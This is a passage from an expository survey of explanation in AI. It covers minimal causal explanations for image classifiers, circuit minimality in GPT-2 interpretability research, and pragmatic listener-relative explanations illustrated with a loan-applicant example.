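The last step never goes back to remove a pixel that turned out to be unnecessary. The result is therefore sufficient but not always minimal, and Chockler and colleagues call it an approximate explanation. They compared its size with what other tools would need. LIME fits a simple model to altered versions of the image, Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network, and RISE averages over random masks. These tools rank pixels and do not look for minimal sets, so Chockler and colleagues applied the last step of ReX to each ranking. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the average explanation took up the following share of the image:

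| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
| ConvNext | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 33.6% |

ReX's explanations took up an average of 3–5% of the image for ResNet50 and ConvNext. The paper gives this as the average size overall, but it doesn't hold for ViT, where the averages on the four collections of images ranged from 14% to 22%.

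Comparing explanations by size favours a program designed to find small sets, so the other measures are more informative. When Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches onto photographs without changing the label, about 97% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay outside the patch, compared with 85–92% for the other tools. They also uncovered pixels in order of rank and measured how quickly the network's confidence rose. ReX did best on all four image collections with ResNet50, but LIME did better than ReX on all four with ViT. ReX took about six seconds per image and Grad-CAM about four, including the time to extract a sufficient set.

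### Several minimal explanations

Suppose that the lender's model approves an applicant who has a good income and little debt, and that either fact alone guarantees approval. Each fact is then a minimal explanation, just as each match was when either match alone was enough to burn the forest.

A photograph's classification usually has more than one explanation. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extended ReX to look for several explanations with no pixels in common. For ResNet50, the extended version found at least two in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. The figure fell to 48% when each explanation had to keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. The search took about 15 seconds per image.

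A classifier's decision can in principle have far too many minimal explanations to list. If a classifier labels an image "green" when at least half of its pixels are green, any half of the pixels in an all-green image is a minimal explanation. An all-green image of only ten pixels then has 252 minimal explanations.

A single explanation can hide a fault in the classifier. In one photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", Chockler, Kelly and Kroening found three sufficient sets. Two included part of the racket, but the third was a piece of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either piece of the racket (about 0.23). Someone who saw only a piece of the racket would conclude that the network was working properly. All three sets satisfy Halpern and Pearl's conditions, which provide no reason to report more than one. A developer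 looking for faults needs to see the explanation involving the shorts, much as Bob needed to hear about both milk thieves.

### Losing the classifier's confidence

A small sufficient set also reveals little about how confident the classifier was. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet50 labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.6. Given only the sufficient pixels, ResNet50 kept the label, but its confidence was only 0.04. This is possible because the network divides its confidence among a thousand labels, and "washbasin" only needs a higher score than each of the others.

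Kelly and Chockler therefore define stricter kinds of explanation. A complete explanation must be both sufficient for the label and necessary, meaning that masking it changes the label. They can also require it to keep a given fraction of the original confidence. For the washbasin, the classifier's confidence was about 0.76 when it saw only the complete explanation, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph, and masking the explanation changed the label to "toilet seat". To match the original confidence exactly, they had to leave 82% of the image visible.

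The network was already more than confident enough with the complete explanation, and the pixels that Kelly and Chockler added lowered its confidence, so the result does not mean that it needed 82% of the photograph to identify a washbasin. The washbasin is also an extreme case. Across their experiments, ReX needed about 4% of the image on average to keep the label and about 53% to match the original confidence.

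The 4% explains why a label came first, and the 53% explains why the confidence had a particular value. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows for this, because the user can choose "the confidence was at least 0.5" as the thing to be explained. But someone who only asks "why did it say washbasin?" will get a small patch that the network labels a washbasin with little confidence.

Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was sufficient for the label "ladybug" when everything else in the photograph was masked. Uncovering a few more pixels (their paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The whole photograph was again labelled "ladybug". "Sufficient" in the single-image definition therefore means sufficient against a blank background. If K contained every partly masked version of the photograph, as the revised definition allows,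 these pixels would not count as sufficient.

### Explaining "no tumour"

Chockler and Halpern argue that the revised definition can also explain a negative label, such as "no tumour" for a brain scan. The pixels cited must make "no tumour" likely, and a change that includes at least one of them must be able to produce "tumour". But tumours are so rare that almost any single pixel comes with a very high probability of "no tumour". If the same pixel could have been part of a tumour, it also satisfies the causal condition, so one ordinary pixel would explain why the whole scan is clear.

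Chockler and Halpern propose two changes that leave the definition intact. They take the probabilities from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, so that "tumour" is no longer rare, and they require both scores for a partial explanation, α and β, to be very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. A radiologist would similarly point out the most suspicious areas to a colleague and say why none of them is a tumour. Someone who knows the minimum size of a tumour could also cite healthy pixels spaced too closely for any tumour to fit between them.

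They add that lowering β, the probability that the cited pixels produce the label, can focus the explanation on fewer regions. But if β falls below the proportion of suspected patients who have no tumour, a single pixel will pass again. Their other suggestion avoids this problem by restricting K to scans in which everything outside the suspicious regions is blank.

The proposal is still only a definition. Chockler and Halpern knew of no tool that could explain an absence. The tools for images start by ranking pixels, which is a problem when explaining the absence of a tumour, because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain.

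### Logical guarantees and the cost of computing them

To get a stronger guarantee than a blank background provides, Darwiche, Marques-Silva and others treat the classifier as a logical formula and look for a sufficient feature set, meaning input features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. They then remove every feature they can while keeping the set sufficient. Darwiche's group calls the result a prime implicant, and Marques-Silva's group calls it an abductive explanation. For the refused loan, it is again the low income together with the high debt.

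Kelly and Chockler prove that these sets are exactly the explanations the causal definition gives when K contains every possible input. The logical and causal approaches therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation in the same way but differ in how many inputs it has to cover. Covering every input is reasonable for a loan model with a few features. For photographs, it means including images that nobody will ever see, and Chockler and colleagues say that the resulting explanations are much less intuitive.

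Exact minimality is hard to compute on any of these definitions. Eiter and Lukasiewicz found some cases where causes and explanations can be decided quickly under the older conditions, including tree-shaped causal models in which each variable has a limited number of direct causes. An image classifier's causal model is also a tree, but its label has as many direct causes as the image has pixels, so the result doesn't help with photographs.

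For the single-image definition, Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes entirely from minimality. Checking that the set keeps the label takes one run of the classifier, but checking that no smaller subset would also keep it may require trying every subset. Removing pixels one at a time is not enough, because removing a second pixel can restore a label that removing either pixel alone would lose. A set of 20 pixels has about a million subsets, and ReX's sufficient sets contain about 2,000 pixels on average.

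One can safely test whether a sufficient feature set is minimal by removing features one at a time, because adding a feature to a set that fixes the output cannot unfix it. The difficulty is instead that each test has to cover all the values that the other features could take. Kelly and Chockler say that logic-based methods are practical only for restricted classifiers, such as linear ones or monotonic ones, whose output never falls when the value of a feature rises. The ladybug example shows that image classifiers are not this regular.

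### When one feature affects another

All the image tools assume pixels do not affect one another. Chockler and Halpern think this may be a mistake. They imagine two linked pixels, where switching on the first switches off the second, and a classifier that labels the image "active" if either is on. Switching off the first lets the second come on, so the label stays the same and a but-for test misses the pixel that produced it. They say that no current approach handles such links and that good explanations will have to.

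In the 2026 paper on ReX, Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that covering a cat's ear in an image does not change the colour of its eye, even though the pixels for the ear and eye are correlated because both come from a cat. This seems right if the question is why a program gave a particular image file its label. The correlation is a feature of how images are produced, and only someone asking about that process needs to consider it.

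The defence doesn't extend to loan applications, because a change in someone's income usually affects her other figures. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening accept that the assumption is false for tables of data. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, shows what goes wrong when the purpose of an explanation is to guide action. In his example, which he adapts from earlier work, a bank grants a loan if

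income + 5 × savings > 225,000,

and a person's savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. People with savings of more than 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box.

Renting a safety deposit box doesn't help anyone get a loan, but if everyone who has a box gets a loan, some tools would count the box as a sufficient explanation. Beckers therefore defines sufficiency by what happens under interventions, and there are two obvious ways to do this.

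Suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000 and deposits 25,000. Her savings are then 15,000 + 25,000 = 40,000, and the bank's total is 250,000. Her income and deposit are enough for the loan as long as nobody interferes with her savings. Beckers calls this weak sufficiency. If the bank tells her only that her income and deposit are enough, she may spend 20,000 of her savings, and the bank will refuse the loan because her total has fallen to 150,000. Savings of 45,001 would guarantee the loan whatever happens to the other figures. Beckers calls this direct sufficiency, the same guarantee that a prime implicant provides.

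Rather than always insisting on the stronger guarantee, Beckers proposes that an explanation should also name the variables that must be left alone. "Your income and deposit are enough, provided you don't touch your savings" is safe to act on, although it is longer than a minimality condition on the causes alone would allow. He applies minimality to both the causes and the variables to be left alone, so an explanation may not include an unnecessary variable of either kind.

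Suppose another applicant is refused with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, which give a total of 200,000. If her savings stayed the same, she would need an income of just over 100,000 to be approved. But a higher income also raises her savings, so just over 85,000 is enough. The lower target is correct only if she goes on saving as before, and Beckers would include this condition in the explanation.

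Beckers thinks actual causes are useful when no single change would reverse the decision. An applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000 would get the loan whatever her income, because her deposit of 50,000 is enough by itself. But an income of 250,000 also guarantees the loan without any savings, and an income of 200,000 does not, so on Beckers's definition her earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval. This is worth knowing if she is considering taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending her savings.

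Beckers proves that all these distinctions disappear if no feature affects another. Weak and direct sufficiency are then equivalent, and the two ways of calculating the income target give the same answer. Tools that assume independent features therefore cannot distinguish advice that is safe to follow from advice that works only if the applicant leaves her savings unchanged. To make that distinction, Beckers assumes complete knowledge of how an applicant's finances affect one another, which he acknowledges is hard to obtain. A lender without this knowledge can still say which figures its model's decision depended on, but not how the others will change when the applicant tries to improve one.

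## Is the smallest circuit the best explanation of a language model's behaviour?

An explanation of a classifier's decision usually cites features of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead explain what a neural network does by citing its internal components. They call a subset of those components a circuit if they think it produces a particular behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that interest in circuits has grown, but that they are not the only way to describe a network's mechanism.

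A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each component computes numbers, called activations, from the activations of earlier components, so the network is a causal model whose equations researchers know exactly. To test whether a component matters, researchers run the model on a text, replace that component's activations with other values, let the later components recompute, and measure how the output changes. To test a circuit, they replace the activations of everything outside it and check whether the output stays roughly the same.

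The result can depend on the replacement value, just as it depended on the masking value for images. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on an activation's usual level. Researchers therefore often use the component's average activation over many texts, or its activation on a similar text with the key words changed.

### How GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name

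*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, found in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences like this.

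Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the contribution it made when the sentence contained three unrelated names. A large drop in the logit difference meant that the head was important. They then looked in the same way for earlier heads that influenced the important ones. The circuit they found has 26 heads, and its main groups carry out three steps:

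1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this information to steer the final heads away from "John".
3. The final heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. The circuit also includes two heads that lower the right name's score, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

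### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when average activations replace everything outside the circuit C. F(M) is the figure for the full model, and C \ K is the circuit with a set of components K removed. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
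- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K within the circuit, so that removing the same components affects the circuit and the model similarly.
- Minimality: for each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each component must make a difference at least once some others are gone.

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. It also met a low standard of minimality, since every head had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of K.

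Completeness was harder to test because there were too many possible sets K to try. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But the circuit failed the hardest test, in which Wang and colleagues built up sets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap then reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

Their toy example shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either works. A circuit made of only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because if we remove that sub-circuit, the model still works through the other one, while the proposed circuit has nothing left. A complete circuit must include both. This larger circuit is also minimal, because each sub-circuit matters once the other is gone.

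Similarly, in GPT-2 small, a smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's performance, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. However, removing whole groups of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

### Comparison with Halpern and Pearl

The toy example has the same structure as the forest fire in which either match was enough. Either sub-circuit alone would satisfy Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition, EX3, but the pair would not. The pair does satisfy Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, because each component matters once we change some of the others. Despite its name, their criterion is closer to the repaired test for an actual cause than to EX3. The 26-head circuit isn't minimal under EX3, since a smaller part of it is at least as faithful.

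The backup heads also show a difference from Halpern and Pearl's test for a cause. Let N be 1 if the name movers are working, B be 1 if the backup heads are intact, T be 1 if the backup heads take over, and A be 1 if the model gives the right answer:

T = min(B, 1 − N) and A = max(N, T).

Normally N and B are 1 and T is 0. If we set N to 0, the answer depends on B, so the backup heads satisfy Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion. But part (b) of Halpern and Pearl's 2005 test requires the answer to stay right when N is 0 and T is held at its original value of 0. It doesn't, so the backup heads are not a cause of the answer. They are like the second fire, which would have burned the house if the first had not. These equations simplify the real model, in which four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers even before the name movers were removed.

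Whether the backup heads belong in an explanation depends on what we are trying to explain. We can leave them out if someone asks why the model wrote "Mary" on this occasion, but not if they ask how the model would perform with some of its heads removed.

Several parts of the revised Halpern-Pearl definition carry over to circuits. The test sentences correspond to K, the set of contexts. Faithfulness resembles the requirement that the explanans be enough to produce the explanandum, but because it is averaged over many sentences, a circuit is closer to a partial explanation than to a complete one. Researchers can adopt EX3 directly by requiring that no smaller part of the circuit be faithful.

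None of these criteria measures novelty. They compare a circuit with a model, regardless of what anyone already knows, so a second team that found the same circuit would give it the same scores. Adding EX4 as written would not help. Researchers can read off every activation, so no fact about the activations would be new to them. They don't know which components the behaviour depends on, but EX4 doesn't take that kind of new information into account, as in the case of Mr Johansson's job.

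### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six known circuits, two of which researchers had built into artificial models on purpose. They used three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
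- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection added to it, which is presumably irrelevant.

The two built-in circuits passed all three tests, but the name-completion circuit passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections without making it less faithful, and about 50% of those in another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes a date with a later year.

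The name-completion circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so it is still far from arbitrary.

The circuit's failure on Shi and colleagues' minimality test does not contradict Wang and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues tested heads after removing other heads, while Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time from an otherwise intact circuit. A backup component can pass the first test and fail the second.

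The method of removal also affected the results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, removing the name-completion circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough on its own to judge the circuit's quality.

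### Several minimal circuits in one network

Even with an exact test of faithfulness, "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise.
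- v₆ is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Since v₂ and v₃ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, the output always equals x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it gives the right output for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
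| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

EX3 corresponds to subset-minimality. This network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. All five also meet Wang and colleagues' criteria. They are perfectly complete because removing a component changes the circuit's output and the network's output for exactly the same inputs.

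The smallest circuit is nevertheless a misleading account of the network. Removing v₂ from the network makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, because nothing cancels v₃. Someone who thought v₁ was the whole mechanism would expect no effect. One can discover this mistake only by removing components outside the circuit a few at a time, whereas the faithfulness test removes them all at once.

Researchers have the same problem with trained networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams explained the same model's performance on an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent. A single algorithm can also match several parts of a network equally well under interventions. One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that a circuit help us predict or control the network.

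Finding minimal circuits is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a minimal faithful circuit below a given size, even for a single input, so no known method is always fast. No one knows how hard the problem is without the size limit. Counting the minimal circuits is intractable too, so researchers who find one usually can't tell how many others there are.

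A quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of a popular automated method, which tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. The method can find a circuit with at least one essential component, but may leave many unnecessary ones in it. Hadad and colleagues show that repeating such a search until no single component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but not subset-minimality, because it may still be possible to remove several components together.

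### Larger models

Most of the experimental evidence comes from small networks. Shi and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 small and even smaller models, and Hadad and colleagues experimented on image networks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small to examine the same name-completion task. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Again, only a few heads directly affected the output, but not all of them read from the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

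We can't infer much about current language models from figures such as 87% and 20%, because current models are vastly larger than the ones studied. The mathematical results are more general, since a network of any size can have several minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues' proofs are for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, but language models contain these, so the results also apply to the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models. The proofs describe the worst case, though, so a particular trained model might be easier to analyse.

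### Does a smaller circuit come closer to the truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good explanations have "explanatory virtues", properties that make them more likely to be true. One is simplicity, which they measure by the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Counting a circuit's components is the first kind of measure, and they warn that it is often unclear what counts as one entity.

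The size of the name-completion circuit depends on what is counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each position in the text. The model's multi-layer perceptrons are part of the background, like the oxygen in the house fire. Wang and colleagues left them all in place and did not count them towards the circuit's size, yet the model cannot do the task if all of those after the first layer are removed.

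Hadad and colleagues report that researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to understand. This seems right if the components have nothing in common. But the name-completion circuit is readable mainly because Wang and colleagues sorted its heads into seven groups with distinct functions. Once a reader understands the name movers, the eight backups add only about a sentence to the description. Unlike a count of heads, a measure based on description length would reflect how little the backups add.

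Choosing the smallest circuit for each task can also make the overall account of a model longer. Suppose the smallest circuits for two tasks have three components each and none in common, while slightly larger circuits, with four components each, share three. Covering both tasks takes six components with the smallest circuits but only five with the larger ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit research for paying too little attention to components that several tasks share, and for producing few general laws.

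The way models are trained is another reason to doubt that the smallest faithful circuit is the true mechanism. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. If they are right, training favours redundancy, and a search for the smallest circuit will tend to leave out part of what the network learned.

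Minimality helps keep irrelevant components out of an explanation, as it kept the coin toss out of the explanation of the fire. Beyond that, a circuit's size mostly reflects which units researchers choose, how faithful they require the circuit to be, and how they remove components. If Wang and colleagues had required each head to contribute much more than 1%, they would have had to drop some heads.

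Testing predictions provides better evidence about the mechanism. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, repeating the other name should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the three-step account, but it does not favour the 26-head circuit over the smaller one, since both contain heads that detect repetition. Removing the name movers does distinguish between the circuits. The smaller one implies that the model will then fail, but the model continues to work.

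## How well do listener-relative explanations of AI models work?

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she has little use for a diagram of the components inside its model. She needs to decide what to do before she applies again. Suppose the applicant has a low income and high debt, and can either pay off the debt or do nothing. Paying is worth 1 to her if it reverses the refusal and −1 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. She thinks four rules equally likely:

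| The model refuses people with | Does paying off the debt reverse the refusal? | Reward for paying |
|---|---|---|
| A low income | No | −1 |
| High debt | Yes | 1 |
| Both | Yes | 1 |
| Either | No | −1 |

Before she hears anything, paying has an expected reward of 0, the same as doing nothing. The listener model of Harding and colleagues splits ties evenly, so she pays half the time. The AI model actually refuses only people with both problems, so paying would work, and her average reward is 0.5.

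If the lender tells her "because of your debt", she rules out the first rule. The expected reward of paying rises to (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3, so she pays and gets 1, a gain of 0.5. "Because of your income" is just as true, but it rules out the second rule. The expected reward of paying then falls to (−1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = −1/3, so she does nothing and gets 0, a loss of 0.5. A pragmatic listener makes the same two decisions with more confidence, because a helpful lender would blame the debt only if paying it off would work.

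These figures depend on the tie, but the debt answer is better than the income answer by 1 in every case. If she had leaned slightly towards paying, she would gain nothing from the debt answer and lose 1 from the income answer. If she had leaned the other way, she would gain 1 from the debt answer and nothing from the income answer.

Naming both causes may help her less than naming one. When K includes every kind of applicant, the revised Halpern-Pearl definition favours "her income was low and her debt was high". If she takes this to mean only that each was a cause, she is left with the third and fourth rules, which call for opposite decisions. Her expected reward from paying is again 0, and so is her gain. To help her, the lender has to add that fixing either problem would have been enough.

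### What regulators and developers need

A developer looking for faults in this model can run it on all four kinds of applicant and work out its rule from the results. If a model has hundreds of features, he can't try every combination, so he needs an explanation that lets him predict the model's output for inputs he hasn't tried.

A regulator may want to know whether the model treats people differently because of where they live. She needs to know how often a different postcode would have changed the decision across many applicants, which an explanation of a single refusal can't show. The manipulation game rewards this quantity.

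*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, observes that a developer and a regulator can study the same plot of how much each feature contributed and disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually evaluate such plots for faithfulness, sparsity (how few features they highlight) and stability. The paper points out that these properties describe how an explanation relates to the model, but barely address the question someone asked. For example, the applicant's two answers each name one real cause, so they are equally faithful and sparse, but only one gets her the loan.

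### Pragmatic theories of explainable AI

Tim Miller complained in his review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, that most researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He urged them to build on what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turn this advice into a definition. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences a particular purpose requires. They say there is no fact about how explainable a system is without an audience and a purpose. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, revise the framework using research on AI literacy and describe explanation as a goal-directed activity that depends on its situation.

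Nyrup and Robinson give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. It predicted correctly for 88% of patients in a test on new data. Its developers call it interpretable because it is a linear function of nine features, most of them measures of activity in known brain areas. These features are a good explanation for neuroscientists, who can compare the brain areas with those identified in earlier studies. But a family deciding whether to withdraw life support needs to know how often the model is wrong about patients like their relative, and they can't learn that from the nine features.

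Sometimes the audience doesn't want a causal explanation. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because they would give the same treatment whatever the cause. This fits the listener model, in which information that changes no decision has a gain of 0. But the clinicians did ask what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was designed to support. These questions are about whether to rely on the tool, and a causal explanation doesn't answer them.

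The two theories also differ over whose purposes matter. Harding and colleagues score an explanation by how well it serves the listener's own aims. Nyrup and Robinson take the purpose from the people discussing whether the system is explainable, who may think the audience should be able to do something it hasn't asked to do. For example, an applicant who only wants her loan may never wonder whether the lender's rule is lawful. A regulator using Nyrup and Robinson's definition can still call the model unexplainable to her if she couldn't find out whether the rule is lawful. This seems to be an advantage where the law protects people who don't know they need protection.

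### Guessing what the applicant can do

The lender could give the applicant a useful answer because we assumed that she could pay off her debt. Suppose instead that she can't pay it off but could take a second job, and that the rewards are the same. "Because of your income" now has a gain of 0.5, and "because of your debt" has a gain of -0.5. If the lender thinks both situations are equally likely, each answer has an expected gain of 0, so neither is better than saying nothing.

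Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make a general objection of this kind. They consider explanations that highlight a few features, including the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give. Such explanations are useful only on assumptions that are easy to miss:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something the person can actually do.
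- The training data are enough to compare changes in different features.
- The features matter only to this decision.
- The model stays the same over time, never penalises an improvement, and has only two possible outcomes.

Each assumption can fail for our applicant. In the data, people may differ by 5,000 in debt about as often as they differ by 5,000 in income, but we can't tell from this whether she would find it easier to owe 5,000 less or earn 5,000 more. She might pay off her debt by selling the car she drives to work, and lose her income as a result. If the lender updates its model before she reapplies, paying off the debt may no longer get her the loan.

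Barocas and colleagues also find a paradox in the idea that these explanations respect a person's autonomy. To suggest changes an applicant could make, the lender must know a good deal about her life, which she may not want to share. If the lender picks the changes without that knowledge, it decides for her which options she will consider. Either way, choosing which features to mention gives the lender power that nobody checks.

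One response is to mention several changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement of how the inputs would have to differ for the model to give another result. It treats the smallest such change as the ideal, but says that a varied set of changes will often be more informative. Telling our applicant that "less debt or a higher income would have been enough" gains her 0.5 whichever of the two she can manage. So when we don't know the listener's aims, we have a reason to give a longer explanation than minimality allows. That reason is weaker when the model has hundreds of features, because someone must then shorten the list.

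Counterfactual explanations suit people in the loan applicant's position. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. The paper also distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one type of sufficient reason. In the ordinary sense of these words, paying off the debt is sufficient for the loan under the true rule but not necessary, because a higher income would also do. If either the debt or the low income were enough for a refusal, paying off the debt would be necessary but not sufficient, and an applicant who confused the two could pay it off and still be refused.

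Before choosing an answer, a program built on a language model could also ask the applicant whether she can pay off her debt. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) supports research on such conversations, but argues that their timing, tone and pacing, and the program's persona, also shape how people interpret an explanation. The listener model can include some of this as the effort of speaking or understanding, but it can't represent an applicant who believes an answer because it sounded confident.

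### When nobody fully understands the model

Harding and colleagues' assumption that the speaker knows the actual situation is reasonable for a rule with two inputs, but not for a large neural network. Suppose the lender's staff understand their model only roughly, and choose the more useful of the two answers with probability p. An applicant who takes their word for it has an expected gain of

0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

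She gains 0.3 on average if they are right 80% of the time, and nothing if they are guessing. If they are systematically wrong, she would do better without them.

The listener may also lack the concepts he needs. In an example of Nyrup and Robinson's, a system uses traffic cameras to predict congestion at a junction, and investigators discover that its rule is simple: activity in a certain group of pixels makes congestion more likely. The value of this discovery depends on what the pixels show:

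- If they are scattered across several cameras, they correspond to nothing a traffic planner has a word for.
- If they show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, the planner can work out whether the system will still be reliable when roadworks divert traffic.
- If they show a car park in another part of the city, the planner understands what the rule refers to but not why it works.

The rule is equally simple and true in all three cases, but the listener model handles the turn-off best. It can't represent what a planner would learn about the scattered pixels, because the planner's causal models contain no variable for them. For the car park, the planner also needs to learn what connects it to the junction. Nyrup and Robinson list three further obstacles: the explainer may keep information secret, the audience may not know the technical vocabulary, and the system may be too complex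 to reason about even for someone who knows it.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

One way to test whether someone has learned how a model works from an explanation is to ask them to predict the model's outputs. This is close to a developer's real task, and the result doesn't depend on whether the person liked the explanation.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) uses this test on an image classifier. Bayesian teaching chooses training examples by simulating what a learner would conclude from them, much as the speaker in the listener model chooses her words by simulating a literal listener. It selects pixels in the same way to make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most. In the experiment, people who saw helpful examples and maps selected by this method predicted the classifier's labels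 more accurately than people who saw no explanation. A harder test is whether the method can identify in advance which explanations will make people's predictions worse, since a genuine training example can mislead people, as the lender's true answer about income can.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people expect an AI to make the same decisions they would if they have no explanation, and that when they see a saliency map, they compare it with the explanation they would have given. The theory measures this comparison with a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, in which generalisation from one thing to another falls exponentially as the two become less similar. In a preregistered study, the theory's numerical predictions matched what participants thought the AI would do.

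This suggests that if a classifier highlights the part of a photograph that a person would have chosen, he will expect it to share his judgement, even if it uses that part in a way he would reject. Harding and colleagues assume a listener who starts with probabilities for different causal models. Yang and colleagues' participants instead started by assuming that the classifier would judge as they did, so a speaker who wants to help them must correct that assumption first.

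In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict the outputs of classifiers for text and tables. The explanations clearly improved people's predictions in very few cases, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped. All these experiments are several years old and used classifiers, so they tell us little about how well people can predict a current language model.

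### Relying too much on the model

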